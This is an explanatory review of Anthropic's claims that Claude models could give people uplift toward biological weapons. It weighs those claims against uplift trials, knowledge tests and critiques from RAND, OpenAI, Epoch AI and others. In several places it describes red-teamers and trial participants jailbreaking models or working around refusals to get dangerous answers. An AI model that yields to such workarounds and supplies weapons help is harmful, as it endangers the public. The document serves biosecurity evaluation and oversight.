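# Anthropic's claims about Claude and biological weapons, and the evidence for and against them

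## What Anthropic has claimed since 2023

Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of large language models. These are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions, write, and work through long tasks with software tools. Since July 2023 the company has warned that such models could help people make biological weapons, and since May 2025 it has put extra protections on its strongest models for that reason. It has made these claims in Senate testimony, blog posts and "system cards", the test reports it publishes with its models. The strength of the wording varies widely, sometimes within one document.

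Most of the claims concern *uplift*, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the internet alone. A model that recites an alarming fact gives no uplift if a search engine quickly returns the same fact. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) uses the internet as the baseline because it is the easiest alternative for a would-be attacker. Uplift experiments compare the results of a group that has the model and the internet with those of a control group that has only the internet.

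It also matters who gets the help, and for what. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 (for "chemical and biological") if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential, and to use it. These people lack know-how that many specialists have. CB-2 concerns weapons nobody has made before. Here the user is a well-resourced team with competent scientists, which lacks one of the few world-leading specialists such a project needs, and the danger is a model that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise". A model could easily be good enough to coach a beginner through known work and still be useless as a replacement for a top researcher. (The CB-1 user is also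 not quite a *novice*, a person with little or no laboratory experience in biology, since a science graduate may have had some.)

### The 2023 testimony and the red-teaming post

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified about AI and biological weapons before a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) wrote that some steps in causing harm with biology require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI systems could supply this knowledge, and found that they could supply some of it, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems of 2025 and 2026, Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces", which would greatly widen the range of people able to carry out a large-scale attack.

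The written forecast was conditional on nobody putting appropriate guardrails in place. Amodei seems to have dropped this condition from that sentence when speaking, judging by the quotation in the Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*. Anthropic did add guardrails, so a lack of AI-assisted attacks by 2026 would not prove Amodei wrong. The part of the forecast that can be checked is what a model can do for someone when its safeguards are off.

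Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published a day later, described the underlying work. Red teaming means trying to get bad behaviour out of a system before someone else does. Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours with the model, using a private interface without the public product's monitoring. They learned to "jailbreak" it by wording requests so that it gave answers it would normally refuse. The model sometimes produced detailed, accurate knowledge at an expert level, though this was infrequent in most, but not all, of the areas studied. Larger models did better, and Anthropic expected access to software tools to help them further.

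Anthropic concluded from this that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and could enable some tasks the attacker could not otherwise do. It called both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast", and thought the risk might become real in two to three years, "rather than five or more".

That is a claim about uplift, but Anthropic had not yet published a measurement of it. The post describes experts probing a model and mentions no control group. It lists a comparison of the model with a search engine under future research, as "a very important experiment". Anthropic also withheld the number of experts, the tasks and the scores. Amodei offered senators private briefings and said that the officials and researchers already briefed had all found the results disquieting. There is a decent argument for withholding these details,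 since a list of the steps where a model helps most would be useful to an attacker, but it meant that readers in 2023 could not check the size of the effect.

### The ASL-3 decision of May 2025

Anthropic formalized this worry in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, and ties protections to the thresholds. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that stronger protections are mandatory when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it.

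The relevant threshold in 2025 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model would reach it if it could "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) in obtaining, producing or deploying one. All Claude models before May 2025 ran under AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), which includes training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's policy required ASL-3 if a model crossed the CBRN threshold or if the company could not show that the model was safely below it.

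Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the threshold for AI Safety Level 3 protections, but it could not conclude the same about Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some stand-in tasks for weapons work, and that some outside testers reported that it "performed qualitatively differently from any model they previously tested".

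Anthropic described its May 2025 decision to treat Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model as "precautionary and provisional". It was still evaluating the model, did not announce that it had crossed the threshold, and reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if the results allowed. One commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quoted that phrase and admitted to being "slightly confused" about how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic only treats as if it had. The difference depends on what the tests can establish. Anthropic has to show that a model is below the threshold to rule out a danger, and it may fail to do so either because the model is above the threshold or because the tests are too imprecise to settle a close case. The decision is consistent with either explanation, so citing it as proof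 that Claude can help a science graduate build a weapon goes further than Anthropic did. Anthropic did firmly conclude that Opus 4 did not need the stricter ASL-4.

The core of the new protections is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read Claude's inputs and outputs and block a limited range of content. Despite the CBRN label, they at first covered only biological weapons. They are meant to stop extended assistance rather than single, commonly available facts, because the experts Anthropic consulted expected AI to contribute mostly through repeated help with slow, failure-prone processes. Anthropic again withheld the details of its threat scenarios, this time to avoid encouraging attempts. ASL-3 also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model from theft.

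According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its bioweapon classifiers had not run on its contractors' traffic between May 2025 and April 2026, most of the classifiers' first year in use.

### Why biology comes first

In September 2025 Anthropic explained why it gives priority to biology, even though criminals can misuse Claude for fraud or hacking much more easily. A virus can spread far beyond its first target, so the worst case is unusually bad. Made-to-order genetic material has also become cheaper, and standard kits and laboratory equipment are easier to get. Finally, a model can help in real time when someone gets stuck halfway through an unfamiliar procedure. Websites can't do that, and the internet is full of contradictory information.

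The severity of a biological attack explains why even a small probability deserves attention, but not how small that probability is. Cheaper materials would make an attack more feasible with or without Claude, though they also make know-how a larger share of the remaining difficulty. The claim about real-time help is the part of the case that is specific to AI and that experiments can test. Anthropic pointed to a planning trial in which people with Opus 4 scored much higher than an internet-only group, a virology test on which Claude had overtaken experts, and a very small laboratory pilot that found no uplift. It conceded that written plans are "imperfect proxies" for the real thing.

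The post makes a more modest claim about the overall size of the danger than the 2023 testimony did. Anthropic places the subject "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios". It adds in a footnote that the size of the risk, and even the company's ability to estimate it, is "a source of healthy debate within Anthropic".

### The thresholds in 2026

By February 2026, Anthropic was treating novel chemical and biological weapons as a separate threat model in its risk reports. In June it released one new model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5 went to a restricted group with some safeguards lifted, and Claude Fable 5 went to everyone with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier fired, a less capable Claude model answered instead.

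Anthropic gave its explanation in August, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), and made a much stronger claim than it had in 2025. It wrote that its assessments show Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, which it defined as capabilities the actor "could not find anywhere else". Anthropic also extended its concern to states, citing a US intelligence assessment that several probably maintain offensive biological and chemical programmes, and arguing that raw access to frontier models could accelerate those programmes.

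The same update cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in Anthropic's testing, mostly by letting through everyday health and classroom questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Anthropic said this left Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development, a serious drawback for a company that calls biology and medicine AI's greatest opportunity. Its willingness to accept that drawback suggests that it believes its warning, but is not separate evidence that the warning is right.

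Anthropic's September card for Mythos 5.1 varies in how confidently it describes models as having reached CB-1, the threshold for known weapons. In the summary, Anthropic judges that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". In the body, it finds it "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes, and describes earlier models as "conservatively treated" as if they did. After the automated test results, it concludes only that the model's capabilities "may cross" the threshold. The more cautious statements appear alongside the evidence and are safer to quote. Later that month, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again used cautious wording: "we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities". Anthropic does not treat every new model this way. It judged that Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable than the recent Opus models, would give limited uplift to people who otherwise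 could not make such weapons, and was unsure how much the model might speed up people with existing expertise.

Strictly speaking, the question Anthropic left open in May 2025 is still open. The company also has less reason to settle it now, because, as it notes in the Mythos 5.1 card, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold once the protections for that threshold are in place.

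Anthropic has argued more about CB-2, and has so far concluded that its models do not reach it. It considered four weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 disqualifying: few new ideas, poor strategic judgement, a poor sense of its own accuracy, and mistakes that take real expertise to catch. Experts who tested the model without safeguards rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple search) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, defined as saving an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts rated the model on a par with a knowledgeable specialist and a third gave it 0, which suggests that these ratings are noisy.

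The results of one exercise were less reassuring. Five biologists with doctorates, each working with a specialist in language models, had 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. The teams with a specialist in plant disease scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from those of the generalists. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that generalists had largely closed the expertise gap. The exercise had only five teams and a defensive task, but it is relevant to CB-2, which is about making up for missing specialists.

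Anthropic reached the same verdict on Opus 5.5 in September because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, urged Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, enlarge the human exercises and commission independent assessments.

In November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 also fell short of the threshold for novel weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results from the model's system card. Graders thought that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but objected that Anthropic had not made clear how high the number would have to be to cross the threshold, and that a method that registers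 one modest improvement after another may not catch a sudden jump in advance. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes to the RSP, so verdicts from before and after that change are not strictly comparable.

### The forecast against the record

The two to three years in Amodei's forecast ended between July 2025 and July 2026. At the start of that period, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude could significantly help people with basic technical training. In September 2025 it saw "clearer warning signs", but acknowledged that Claude could not do science on its own at an expert level. Shortly after the period ended, it wrote that Fable 5 could provide significant uplift. These later statements support the forecast's direction and rough timing. A major reservation is that Anthropic made the forecast, set the thresholds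 and ran most of the tests itself. Actual misuse is a separate matter, although Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biology among seven areas in which the company disrupted malicious users.

In its later statements, Anthropic has not claimed that models supply *all* the missing pieces, as Amodei warned in 2023 they might. In September 2026 the people who red-teamed Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic were still finding errors of scale by a factor of ten or more, and yield and dose figures that were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch such errors, but those who did not, a group that includes the beginners Amodei warned about, carried them into their plans.

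## Planning trials by RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic

In a planning trial, people write a plan for a hypothetical biological attack and experts grade it. Nobody makes anything, so the trial measures uplift only in planning. The research organisation RAND and the AI company OpenAI each published a planning trial in January 2024, six months after Anthropic's first warnings, and neither found a statistically significant effect. Anthropic's May 2025 trial found a large effect.

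### RAND's null result

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had twelve teams of three play malicious groups in four scenarios, from a doomsday cult to a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others each also had one of two unnamed chatbots from 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to write an operational plan. The participants weren't novices, and RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models.

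Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), and met to discuss each plan before finalizing their scores. RAND then multiplied the biological and operational scores and took the square root to get a "viability" score. Under this formula, a plan with uneven scores rates lower than a plan with even scores and the same average. For example, scores of 5 and 1 give a viability of 2.2, while two scores of 3 give 3.

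The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the chatbot teams 3.30, a gap with a p-value of 0.64. If chatbots had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Teams using one of the two chatbots scored slightly above the internet-only teams, and teams using the other scored below them, but neither gap was statistically significant. No plan reached the "satisfactory" part of the scale.

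This result is weak evidence that chatbots had no effect, because it compares only four teams with eight. Mouton and colleagues estimated that they could have detected a difference of about 1.0 point, and would have needed ten times the sample to detect one of 0.22. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. A study of this size would probably have missed a true gain of 0.8 points, which is more than a fifth of the internet-only average, but would probably have detected a gain of two or three points.

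RAND's researchers acknowledged that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". They also wrote that attack planning lay beyond the models' capabilities, a stronger claim than a null result can support. RAND announced that language models do not increase the risk of an attack by a non-state group. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought this overstated the case because the experiment covered only planning. Walsh also wanted to know why the plans failed. Two plans can get the same low score for different reasons, and a better model might fix only one of them.

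RAND added three more teams, all with chatbots. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans scored lowest and third-lowest of the fifteen. These two teams were the closest in the study to the beginners in Anthropic's warnings. RAND had no similar team without a chatbot, so nobody can tell whether the chatbots helped them.

The third extra team joined late, after RAND noticed that others were struggling to get past the chatbots' refusals. Its members knew language models very well but lacked biological and operational experience. They scored 5.24, the highest of all the teams and almost double the 2.81 average of the ordinary chatbot teams in the same scenario. According to Mouton and colleagues, the team did well on biology mainly because it read the academic literature carefully, and it did not rely on the chatbot for its central tactics.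 The chat logs suggest that the high score did not come from using the team's skill with language models to get dangerous help that others couldn't.

The score is also uncertain because only four judges assessed this plan, and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. A similar reduction would leave the team at about 4.7, below the best ordinary team's 5.11. Walsh and RAND both concluded from the episode that a team's make-up probably matters more than whether it has a chatbot. Team make-up also complicates the main comparison, since one unusual team can shift an average of four teams. One of the internet-only teams, for example, spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario.

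### GPT-4 and the statistical correction

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 100 people: 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4, its best model at the time, as well. Participants answered five questions, one for each stage from the first idea to the release of an agent. Each question concerned a different agent, so that the answers would not form a usable plan. Most answers took 20 to 30 minutes.

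Graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing which involved GPT-4. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how difficult people found it. On average, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and completeness by 0.82 and 0.41. It didn't save time, make the tasks feel easier or lead to more original answers. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, and that none of the differences was statistically significant.

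Critics objected to how OpenAI reached that last conclusion. A researcher who runs many tests will get some "significant" results by luck, and the Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the usual cut-off of 0.05 by the number of tests. OpenAI compared five measures on five tasks in two groups. If that counts as 50 tests, the cut-off drops to 0.001, which is very hard to meet with 25 people on each side of a comparison. In a footnote, OpenAI conceded that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that and made no correction.

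The correction makes sense for someone searching through 50 differences to find the real ones, but less sense for the question most readers had, which was whether GPT-4 makes answers more accurate overall. A single test could answer that, provided the researchers chose it before seeing the data. OpenAI meant the trial as a "tripwire", and it noted that standard statistical methods mostly guard against false alarms, while for a tripwire a missed danger may be far worse than a false alarm.

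"At most" is also too strong. A non-significant result doesn't set an upper limit on an effect, and OpenAI acknowledged that its sample could detect only very large ones. It would be fairer to say that GPT-4 probably helped the biologists a little, but that the trial could not measure precisely how much.

The result for students is harder to interpret because the two groups used different versions of GPT-4. The biologists had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the standard version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. The biologists' larger gain may therefore be due to their version of the model rather than their expertise, and the students' gain of 0.25 may understate how much an unrestricted GPT-4 could have helped them. The students were also more educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25.

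Two features of the scoring may have distorted the results, probably in opposite directions. Anyone who missed an early step got no credit for later ones, which is realistic, but as Walsh noted, it gives someone who made one early mistake about the same score as someone who knows nothing. Completeness scores may have favoured the GPT-4 groups simply because language models write long answers, while people searching the web don't write down everything they find. The same bias could affect any trial that grades text against a checklist.

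### Anthropic's 2025 trial

The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists Anthropic as the only one of seven AI companies with a human uplift trial. OpenAI had also run one, but it was a year and a half old by then and tested an older model.

Anthropic published its results in the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Groups of 8 to 10 contractors had up to two days to draft a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a web research tool and Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

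The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the Sonnet 4 group 42% ± 11% and the Opus 4 group 63% ± 13%. Anthropic divided each model group's score by the control group's, which gave an uplift of 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. (The rounded scores give 1.68 and 2.52.) The Sonnet 4 figure may be a little low, since that group used an early version of the model that was probably less capable.

Every participant's plan had critical failures, with or without Claude, though Anthropic later added that the Claude groups had substantially fewer of them. A plan that scored 63% would therefore still have failed, and the score doesn't measure how close the plan came to producing a weapon.

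Anthropic had decided that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of at least 5×, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift of 2.53× was in the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged it close enough to 2.8× that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. The margin was indeed small. With a control score of 25%, a score of 70% would have reached 2.8×, seven points above Opus 4's score. The ratio is also very sensitive to the control score. If the 8 to 10 people in the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have given an uplift of about 2.86×, above the threshold.

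The upper threshold is stranger. Five times 25% is 125%, which nobody can score if the scale ends at 100%. The alternative of 0.8 doesn't clearly help, because Anthropic did not define "raw uplift":

- If it means a raw score of 80%, a group could reach it, and Opus 4 fell 17 points short.
- If it means a gain of 80 percentage points, a group starting from 25% would need 105%.
- Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, suggest that it may mean the gain divided by the model group's score. In that case 0.8 is the 5× threshold written differently, since a score that is five times the baseline consists of four-fifths gain. It would again require 125%.

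So on two of the three readings, no model could have reached the upper threshold in this trial, however dangerous it was.

Deloitte's biosecurity staff also spent three days questioning the models directly, including versions without safeguards. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process, while Sonnet 4's improvements were too small to matter much. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. These findings agree with the trial's results but are not fully independent of them, because Deloitte also graded the trial's plans.

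### Standard deviation or standard error

The strength of the 2025 result depends on what the ± sign means, which Anthropic did not define beside the scores. It could be a standard deviation, which measures how much individual participants differ, or a standard error, which measures the uncertainty in the group's average. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, so with nine people it is a third as large.

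These estimates assume that each group had nine people. If ±13 is a standard deviation, the 38-point gap between Opus 4 and the control group is about six times its standard error, so chance is a very poor explanation. The true uplift is then probably between 1.8× and 3.6×, a range that includes the 2.8× line and excludes 5×. If ±13 is a standard error, the gap is only about twice its standard error, which is at the edge of statistical significance, and the plausible range runs from no uplift to more than 7×.

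The first reading is much more likely. With nine people, a standard error of 13 points implies a standard deviation of 39. On a scale from 0 to 100 with an average of 25, nearly everyone would then have to score close to 0 or close to 100, and near-perfect scores are hard to reconcile with critical failures in every plan. The figure could also be the half-width of a 95% confidence interval, in which case the gap is about four standard errors and still convincing. Unless the scale runs well past 100%, the trial shows that Opus 4 helped these people write higher-scoring plans.

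### Epoch AI's verdict

Ho and Berg reviewed the published biological risk tests of eight AI companies for the research group Epoch AI. They complained that Anthropic disclosed neither its rubric nor the origin of its thresholds. They accepted that a rubric might help an attacker, but doubted that this could explain all the missing details, such as the range of possible scores. They wrote that outsiders can "do little more than take what the labs say on trust" for many of the tests, even though companies have an incentive to test too little or underreport what they find.

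Anthropic still did better than its competitors. It described ten kinds of biological test for Opus 4 and set thresholds for most of them. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta set no clear thresholds for individual tests, and the other four companies had apparently published no results.

Ho and Berg concluded that the existing tests are not strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating ASL-3. These conclusions are consistent because ASL-3 applied unless Anthropic could rule out the danger, and a small trial with a result near the threshold can't rule it out. Underreporting is also less of a concern here, since Anthropic reported a result that committed it to costly protections.

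### Why Anthropic and RAND disagree

Anthropic describes RAND's 2023 experiment as having "a similar research design", though the designs were less similar than that suggests. It attributes the different result to models having become substantially better by mid-2025.

| | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 12 main teams of three, with relevant experience | 50 biologists and 50 students | Groups of 8–10 contractors |
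| Time | Up to 80 hours each over seven weeks | Up to 5 hours | Up to two days |
| Models | Two chatbots from 2023, safeguards on | GPT-4, refusals removed for biologists only | Claude 4 models, safeguards removed |
| Task | Plan for a whole attack | Five separate questions | Plan for acquiring a weapon |
| Grading | Overall feasibility, eight judges | Rubric, graders blinded | Rubric, Deloitte |
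| Result with a model | 0.22 points lower out of 9, not significant | Accuracy up 0.88 (biologists) and 0.25 (students) out of 10, not significant | From 25% to 63% with Opus 4 |

Safeguards are another possible explanation. One of the two chatbots RAND tested refused so many questions that its users went back to searching the web, and users of the other lost time working around its restrictions. RAND tested products as the public could use them, whereas Anthropic tested what its model could do without safeguards.

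Time may also matter, because a team with seven weeks can find and read most of what a chatbot would have told it, while a person with two days can't. Part of the uplift Anthropic measured may therefore be speed, which would help a patient attacker less. Finally, RAND's judges assessed whether a whole plan would work, while Deloitte's rubric gave credit for individual steps. A model that improved many steps but left one fatal mistake would score well with Deloitte and poorly with RAND.

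But RAND's small sample can't explain the disagreement. If the ± figures are standard deviations, Anthropic's effect was about three standard deviations. An effect that size among RAND's teams would have been well over two points on the viability scale, and RAND could detect a difference of one point.

Anthropic's own results best support its explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gone through the same trial a few months earlier, and under Deloitte's updated rubric its uplift was 1.53×, compared with 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4. Uplift rose with more capable models while the trial design stayed roughly the same. Better models therefore probably explain much of the difference between the two studies, but these trials don't show how much. Running Anthropic's trial on a 2023 model with its safeguards off would test this much better than comparing two studies that differ in almost everything.

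RAND has since published the opposite view. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that flawed safety assessments may create a false sense of security, partly because those assessments overstate the importance of tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to learn from text.

### Trials with newer models

In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported two further planning trials, this time with biologists who had doctorates but no weapons experience. In the first, participants had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult but already published piece of virology. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Counting these failures is more informative than a percentage score because it shows how far a plan is from working.

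Protocols written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. Anthropic called the Mythos Preview protocols significantly better than those of the internet-only group, which had just six people. Its threshold for a notable result was an average below 1.8 critical failures, and even the best protocol had two. Opus 4.6 did worse than its predecessor, which suggests a lot of noise in the results, though the Opus 4.5 group also had four days instead of three to use its 16 hours.

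Anthropic also had Mythos Preview write the protocol by itself five times, with extra software tools, and these attempts averaged 4.0 critical failures. Biologists with doctorates did no better with the model than the model did alone. Five attempts aren't many, but if the result holds up, a person with much less training might obtain a protocol of similar quality, though they would be less able to find its mistakes.

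In the second trial, which had no control group, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Graders judged no plan to be both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they rated the results as similar to those of earlier models. They noticed that the model sometimes elaborated on a user's unworkable idea without questioning it.

The participants in both trials were better qualified than the science graduate in Anthropic's CB-1 threshold. For Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic also asked its own STEM fellows to try to design a new or enhanced agent with the model's help. Reviewers found their plans only marginally feasible, with significant gaps in the laboratory and operational steps. The fellows said the model helped them sort good ideas from bad, but that they needed their own expertise to ask questions that got useful answers. But their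 task was harder than the one in CB-1, which only requires help with an existing weapon.

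## Knowledge tests and laboratory trials

Biology experiments often fail, and part of Anthropic's worry is that a model could help a beginner work out why. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, designed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure how well AI systems troubleshoot such failures. Its questions concern problems with complex virology procedures, and many include images. Ho and Berg explain that the answers aren't supposed to be on the internet, and many depend on tacit knowledge. Expert virologists who could search the web averaged 22.1% on questions from their own sub-areas.

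Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude had gone from scoring below the experts to comfortably above them within a year. Competitors' models also improved. According to the evaluation group METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virologists in early 2025 on questions in their own specialities.

Ho and Berg consider the VCT more informative about biological risk than the other two tests AI companies use most. One often resembles a science quiz. The other includes questions based on published protocols with errors added, but an attacker could look up the correct version. They warn that even on a good test, high scores are harder to interpret than low ones. A model that fails probably adds little danger, but one that passes may or may not help anyone in practice. The VCT could therefore help Anthropic rule out danger only while Claude scored poorly on it.

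### Novices with and without models

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of this knowledge beginners could get out of the models. Most of the researchers worked at SecureBio or at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between tasks with language models and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had STEM backgrounds and could program, typically did one long computer task each, with or without models. The study used eight sets of tasks, including the VCT, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest.

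In the headline result, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as the control group (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is probably an odds ratio, since the paper labels its interval as one. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and they rise faster than the success rate. Accuracy was about 5% in the control group and just over 17% among novices with models, a ratio closer to 3.4, which is still a large effect.

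On the VCT, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, and experts scored 22.2%. These scores look low because each question lists between 4 and 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true statements and no others. If every question had five statements, the scores would correspond to judging a single statement correctly about 55% of the time for novices alone, 77% for novices with models and 74% for experts. So novices without models did little better than guessing, and models brought them to roughly the experts' level. The improvement looks fivefold because the scoring is so strict.

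Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The comparison may favor the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. It also depends on the ten participants from outside STEM, who answered the questions of this type.

Models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, experts 32.5% and novices with models 25.3%. The novices evidently missed some correct answers that the models could produce, and Zhang and colleagues found that those who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Novices were also bad at judging whether an answer was right. Those with models were correct only about 45% of the time when they reported complete confidence. In a laboratory, such a mistake would also use up time and materials.

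Models gave no advantage on a long virology design task, where the control group scored 58.2% and the model group 53.4%. This may be because much of the uplift on other tasks came from finding the right information, and the researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper for this one. The result is hard to rely on, however, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

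The study has other limits. Participants knew whether they had a model, which may have affected their effort, and the available models changed during the study. Opus 4 became available halfway through and only 11% of participants used it, so the study is weak evidence about the model that prompted ASL-3. The study also found that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with safeguards, but this is weak evidence about Anthropic's stricter protections because few of them used Opus 4, the only model in the study that had those protections.

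### Tacit knowledge and equipment

All of this work took place at a computer, and sceptics argue that the real obstacles are physical. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) points out that information alone harms nobody, because an attacker still has to make and release a biological agent. It concluded that the models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack. That judgement is now out of date, but the argument about physical obstacles still applies to any model that only gives advice.

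One physical obstacle is tacit knowledge, especially hands-on skills. Another is equipment. Ho and Berg cite virology experts who point out that suitable laboratories are expensive and "difficult to acquire without being noticed".

Brent and McKelvey reject the first objection. They argue that "tacit knowledge" is a single term for many separate abilities, and that a model can put much of what those abilities require into words. Their main example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) recounts that Breivik had no real scientific training, learned from online sources and repeatedly had to solve unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey consider his bomb-making more complex than the laboratory techniques for handling animal viruses. They also questioned three models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about producing a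 known virus, and judged the guidance accurate. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

The example shows that a determined amateur can learn difficult technical work without a teacher. But it is a single case, chosen because the person succeeded, so it doesn't show how many others tried and failed. Breivik also managed without AI. If the internet is enough for such a person, the barrier is lower than sceptics think, but a model also has less to add. The model conversations have a different limitation, because an expert's approval of written guidance doesn't show that a beginner could follow it.

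Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, make a more careful version of the argument, drawing on their experience at SecureBio. They think people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but need weeks to months to learn to carry out a whole procedure and recognise common failures, and years to learn to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented. They accept that lacking this last kind of expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but argue that the simplest routes to misuse don't require it. They point to the thousands of students, some still at school, who learn laboratory skills every year. Most students have teachers and a working laboratory, though, so their example is better evidence that the skills are learnable than that someone could learn them alone and in secret.

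The replies about equipment are weaker. Ho and Berg note that many people already have access to a laboratory, and Anthropic points to cheaper kits and materials, so the objection applies less to a student or technician than to someone starting with nothing. Automation could eventually weaken both objections. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. But people built and stocked the laboratory and dealt with some of its breakdowns, and Turner points out that the published demonstrations don't show that a novice could use it for dangerous work.

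### From eight participants to 153

Only laboratory trials test the tacit-knowledge objection directly. Anthropic ran a small one in 2024, in which eight people followed fairly basic protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. It found no sign of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including the internet-only group, and Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may matter less than many people believe. The tasks may also have been too easy, leaving Claude little room to help. With eight people, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

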